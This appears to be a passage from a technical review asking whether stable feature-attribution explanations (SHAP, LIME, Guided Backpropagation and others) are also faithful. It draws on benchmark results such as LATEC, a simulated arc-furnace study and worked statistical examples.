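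MetaQuantus has the same weakness as self-consistency, because it tests whether a measure behaves consistently, not whether it measures the right thing. One measure in the study, *complexity*, scores how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions over the features. It ranked the explainers identically after every slight change, although it never compares an explanation with the model. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid.

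### Models and processes with known answers

If the model is itself a known formula, such as 3x₁ + x₂, the correct explanation can be derived from the formula, which avoids these disputes. Someone still has to choose a baseline and decide how to divide interaction effects among the inputs, but any remaining error comes from the explainer.

Many benchmarks use a weaker test. Their designers build a dataset in which only certain features determine the outcome, train a network on it and treat those features as the correct explanation. Hedström and colleagues caution that these features may not match how the network makes its decisions. Suppose a designer makes loan default depend only on repayment history, but postcode matches repayment history in 95% of cases and the network learns to use postcode. A faithful explainer would report postcode and be marked wrong. The explainer that always returns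 (0,0,1) would name repayment history every time and get full marks for both correctness and stability.

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (2024), Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues used a simulated electric arc furnace, which melts metal to make steel. The inputs include arc power and the carbon injection rate, and the output is the share of carbon in the steel. They could calculate exactly how strongly the simulated output responds to each input. They trained models on about 10,000 simulated batches with increasing amounts of noise added, and compared the explanations with these true sensitivities.

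Their score multiplies each attribution by the feature's value and rescales the results for each batch to run from 0 to 1. It does the same to the true sensitivities. If w̄ and w̄* are the rescaled values, the score is

s = 1 − average of (w̄ − w̄*)²

A perfect match scores 1, and tests with random data scored about 0.55. The gradient-based explainers did well when the model predicted well, but their scores fell as noise made the model worse. Two explainers that average over neighbouring data points did better than the plain gradient. LIME and SHAP did poorly even without noise.

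The advantage of averaging is some evidence that a more stable explainer can be more correct. The furnace test used LightGBM models, whose output changes in steps, so the slope at a single point is a poor guide to the overall trend. But Kantz and colleagues compare explanations with the furnace rather than with the model. If noise leads a model to learn the wrong relationships, a faithful explanation of it should match the furnace less well. The falling scores may therefore reflect worse models rather than worse explanations.

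The poor results for LIME and SHAP are also partly due to the score, which multiplies each explanation by the feature values. SHAP values already include each feature's distance from its average, so the multiplication counts the feature's value twice. For example, the true sensitivities of 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 5, 1) are (3, 1, 0), which become (6, 5, 0) after the multiplication. If the averages are zero, SHAP correctly returns (6, 5, 0), but the multiplication turns this into (12, 25, 0) and reverses the order of the first two features. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their metric favours explainers that report rates of change.

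Models that have learned nothing can also score well above the 0.55 baseline. In a test on a simpler artificial dataset, neural networks trained on random data scored about 0.75 with gradient-based explainers, because multiplying both sides of the comparison by the same feature values makes them more alike.

A third way to get answers is to change something inside a model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features of a language model's internal activity. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates this activity into parts that are easier to interpret. With a linear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third explainer all gave the same results. Their attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the measured effects and −0.05 with their direction, while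 the classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Although the three explainers agreed, they were nearly useless for predicting whether a feature would push the output up or down.

### Does consistency rank explainers correctly?

LATEC has enough explainers to compare the two rankings directly. It covers images, three-dimensional scans and *point clouds* (sets of points that trace an object's surface). Klein and colleagues used three datasets for each type of data and three networks for each dataset. Besides the 11 faithfulness measures, they computed six robustness measures, including the Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity and the three relative stability scores.

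The table gives the average ranks of five explainers, out of 17 for images and 14 for point clouds, where 1 is best. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and LRP attention combines layer-wise relevance propagation with attention weights.

| Explainer | Images, robustness | Images, faithfulness | Point clouds, robustness | Point clouds, faithfulness |
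|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4.2 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Gradient | 5.5 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| LRP attention | 8.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| Gradient × input | 9.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| LIME | 14.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 5.2 |

For images, LIME ranked nearly last in both robustness and faithfulness. For point clouds, it was the least robust explainer but the most faithful, while LRP attention was the most robust but the second least faithful.

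For 15 of the explainers on images, the rank correlation between average robustness and average faithfulness is about 0.5. Without LIME and Kernel SHAP, which did badly on both, it is only about 0.2. On point clouds, the correlation across all 14 explainers is about −0.7, so choosing the most robust explainer would usually mean choosing one of the less faithful ones. Without the three attention-based explainers, which were the most robust, the correlation is still about −0.6.

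Neither figure is precise, because fourteen or fifteen explainers are a small sample and many belong to the same families. But a dependable link between stability and faithfulness should not change sign with the type of data.

Earlier comparisons point in different directions too. In the table, a positive number means that more consistent explanations were also more faithful.

| Study | What it compares | Measure of consistency | Measure of correctness | Correlation |
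|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, images | 15 explainers | Six robustness measures | 11 faithfulness measures | 0.5 |
| Klein and colleagues, point clouds | 14 explainers | Six robustness measures | 11 faithfulness measures | −0.7 |
| Xu-Darme and colleagues | 7 explainers | Lipschitz estimate | Four correctness measures | 0.33 |
| Watson and colleagues | About ten types of model, all explained with SHAP | Cross-model consistency | Infidelity, with the sign reversed | −0.4 |

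Kiourti and colleagues likewise found that the more robust explainers tended to have lower faithfulness correlation. None of these studies used known answers, so the faults of their faithfulness measures also affect the correlations they found.

Metrics grouped under "robustness" also measure different properties. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked first on both the Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity, but 11th or 12th on the three relative stability scores. It could therefore rank as the most consistent explainer in one study and below average in another, even if both used the same networks and images.

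### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation shows what can go wrong when stability decides the ranking, because its results depend heavily on the test.

| Test | Result for Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|
| Stability under small input changes on VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18 (Decker and colleagues) | Most stable single explainer |
| Lipschitz estimate on images (Klein and colleagues) | 2nd of 17 |
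| Relative stability on images, three scores (Klein and colleagues) | 11th or 12th of 17 |
| Average faithfulness on point clouds (Klein and colleagues) | 2nd of 14 |
| Parameter randomisation on Inception v3 (Adebayo and colleagues) | Failed: heatmap stayed much the same for some layers |

The first and last results probably have a common cause. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps largely follow the outlines in a picture. Adding a little noise or randomising a layer of the network hardly changes those outlines, so the method scores well on the noise test and badly on the randomisation test.

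Guided Backpropagation's high rank for faithfulness on point clouds is a reason not to dismiss it altogether. An explainer can find features whose removal lowers the network's output even if it doesn't show how the network uses them, and outlines are often important for recognising an object. Guided Backpropagation might therefore be useful for finding roughly which parts of an input affect a network's output, but it is not a reliable guide to what the network has learned, however stable its explanations are.

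### Making one explainer more stable

Different explainers can have different biases, so it is more informative to make one explainer more stable and see whether it also becomes more faithful. *Is your explanation stable?* does this with the method mentioned earlier, the median test for feature attributions, which averages each feature's middle attributions. With ten noisy copies of the input and a 95% confidence interval for the median, the published formula averages the second-lowest through eighth-lowest values. It drops one value at the bottom and two at the top, so the result is slightly too low on average.

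The method made explanations much more stable. For RISE on the image network DenseNet-169, the average standard deviation of a pixel's attribution under noise fell from 0.116 to about 0.05. LIME and the gradient also became significantly more stable, while Score-CAM, which was already stable, barely changed.

The effect on faithfulness depended on how the researchers measured it. The standard test inserts or deletes the highest-ranked pixels of the original image, and its scores changed only slightly. A "robust" version applies the same heatmap to noisy copies of the image and averages the scores. This average rose significantly.

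The robust test somewhat favours the method, because a heatmap built from noisy copies of an image describes the model's typical behaviour around that image, which is what the test measures. The improvement is real for a user who wants to know how the model treats similar images. The standard test is more relevant to why the model made this particular prediction, and the large gain in stability made little difference to its results.

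The results were better for text. When the researchers applied the method to LEMNA, an explainer for networks that read text one word at a time, its stability, standard faithfulness and robust faithfulness scores all improved. LEMNA randomly samples altered inputs, so part of its instability is probably noise, which averaging removes.

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and a related technique to their explainers and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or robustness. Yeh and colleagues had found large gains in stability and smaller gains in faithfulness. The two studies used different measures and ways of combining the results, so the benefit of smoothing may depend on both.

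### Can instability reveal a bad individual explanation?

A lender that has already chosen SHAP might want to know which of a day's thousand explanations to distrust, rather than how SHAP ranks against other explainers. Studies such as LATEC cannot identify those explanations, because they combine the scores for many inputs before comparing explainers.

The answer can even be the opposite of the one for explainers. In the earlier discussion of bias and noise, explainer A has no bias but a lot of noise, and explainer B has little noise but a squared bias of 1. Suppose the amount of noise varies between three inputs.

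| Explainer and input | Average squared distance between runs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| A, input 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A, input 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B, input 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| B, input 2 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| B, input 3 | 0.3 | 1.15 |

Within each explainer, the correlation between instability and error is 1, so the least stable explanation is always the worst. Pooling all six rows gives a correlation of −0.83, which makes instability look like a sign of quality. A useful experiment would therefore calculate the correlation across inputs for one explainer at a time, using a model whose correct attributions are known.

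Real explainers would not reach a correlation of 1, because their bias also varies between inputs. If noise and squared bias vary equally and independently, the formula from the previous section gives a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. That would be high enough to decide which explanations to check first. If the explainer had no randomness, the lender would have to compare explanations of neighbouring inputs instead, and some of the unstable explanations would be correct.

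The closest experiment with known answers is Zaman and Srivastava's test of written explanations. On fact-checking, CC-SHAP performed far too close to chance to catch individual errors. This result may not carry over to explainers such as LIME, because CC-SHAP measures how well an explanation matches its answer, not how stable it is.

### Can instability identify unreliable features?

An explanation can be right about its top feature but wrong about its fifth. The best evidence that consistency helps with individual features comes from re-explaining graph networks, where lowering the scores of unstable edges improved agreement with the known important edges in all 16 main comparisons. These networks are a favourable case, though, because they base their predictions on the edge scores.

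The median test can also mark individual features as important, unimportant or undecided. A threshold first splits the attributions into a high and a low group. The test then counts how many of the ten noisy copies give a feature an attribution above the threshold. If the feature's median attribution were exactly at the threshold, each copy would have an even chance of falling above it. The probability of nine or more copies doing so would be 11/1024, or about 1.1%, and the probability of eight or more would be 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a feature therefore counts as important only if at least nine of the ten copies give it an attribution above the threshold.

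This is a sensible way to stop readers from relying on noise, but it has two limits. First, some features can pass as important by chance. An image network such as VGG16 typically takes 224 × 224 pixels, and if every pixel's median were exactly at the threshold, about 540 of the 50,176 would pass. Second, and more seriously, "significantly important" means only that the explainer reliably gives the feature a high attribution. The constant explainer would mark repayment history as important in all ten copies and leave no feature undecided.

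Retraining can reveal a different kind of unreliable feature. Caraker and colleagues consider averages of attributions over M models. If two features belong to different correlated groups, the stability of their order is at least

1 − exp( −MΔ² / (2σ²) )

where Δ is the difference between their average attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, averaging 25 models guarantees a stability of at least 0.96. For two interchangeable features, Δ is zero and the guarantee disappears, so their order remains a coin toss however many models go into the average.

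If two features keep switching order even between averages over many models, the data probably cannot separate them, or can barely do so. But this instability is not evidence that the explanation of any single model is wrong.
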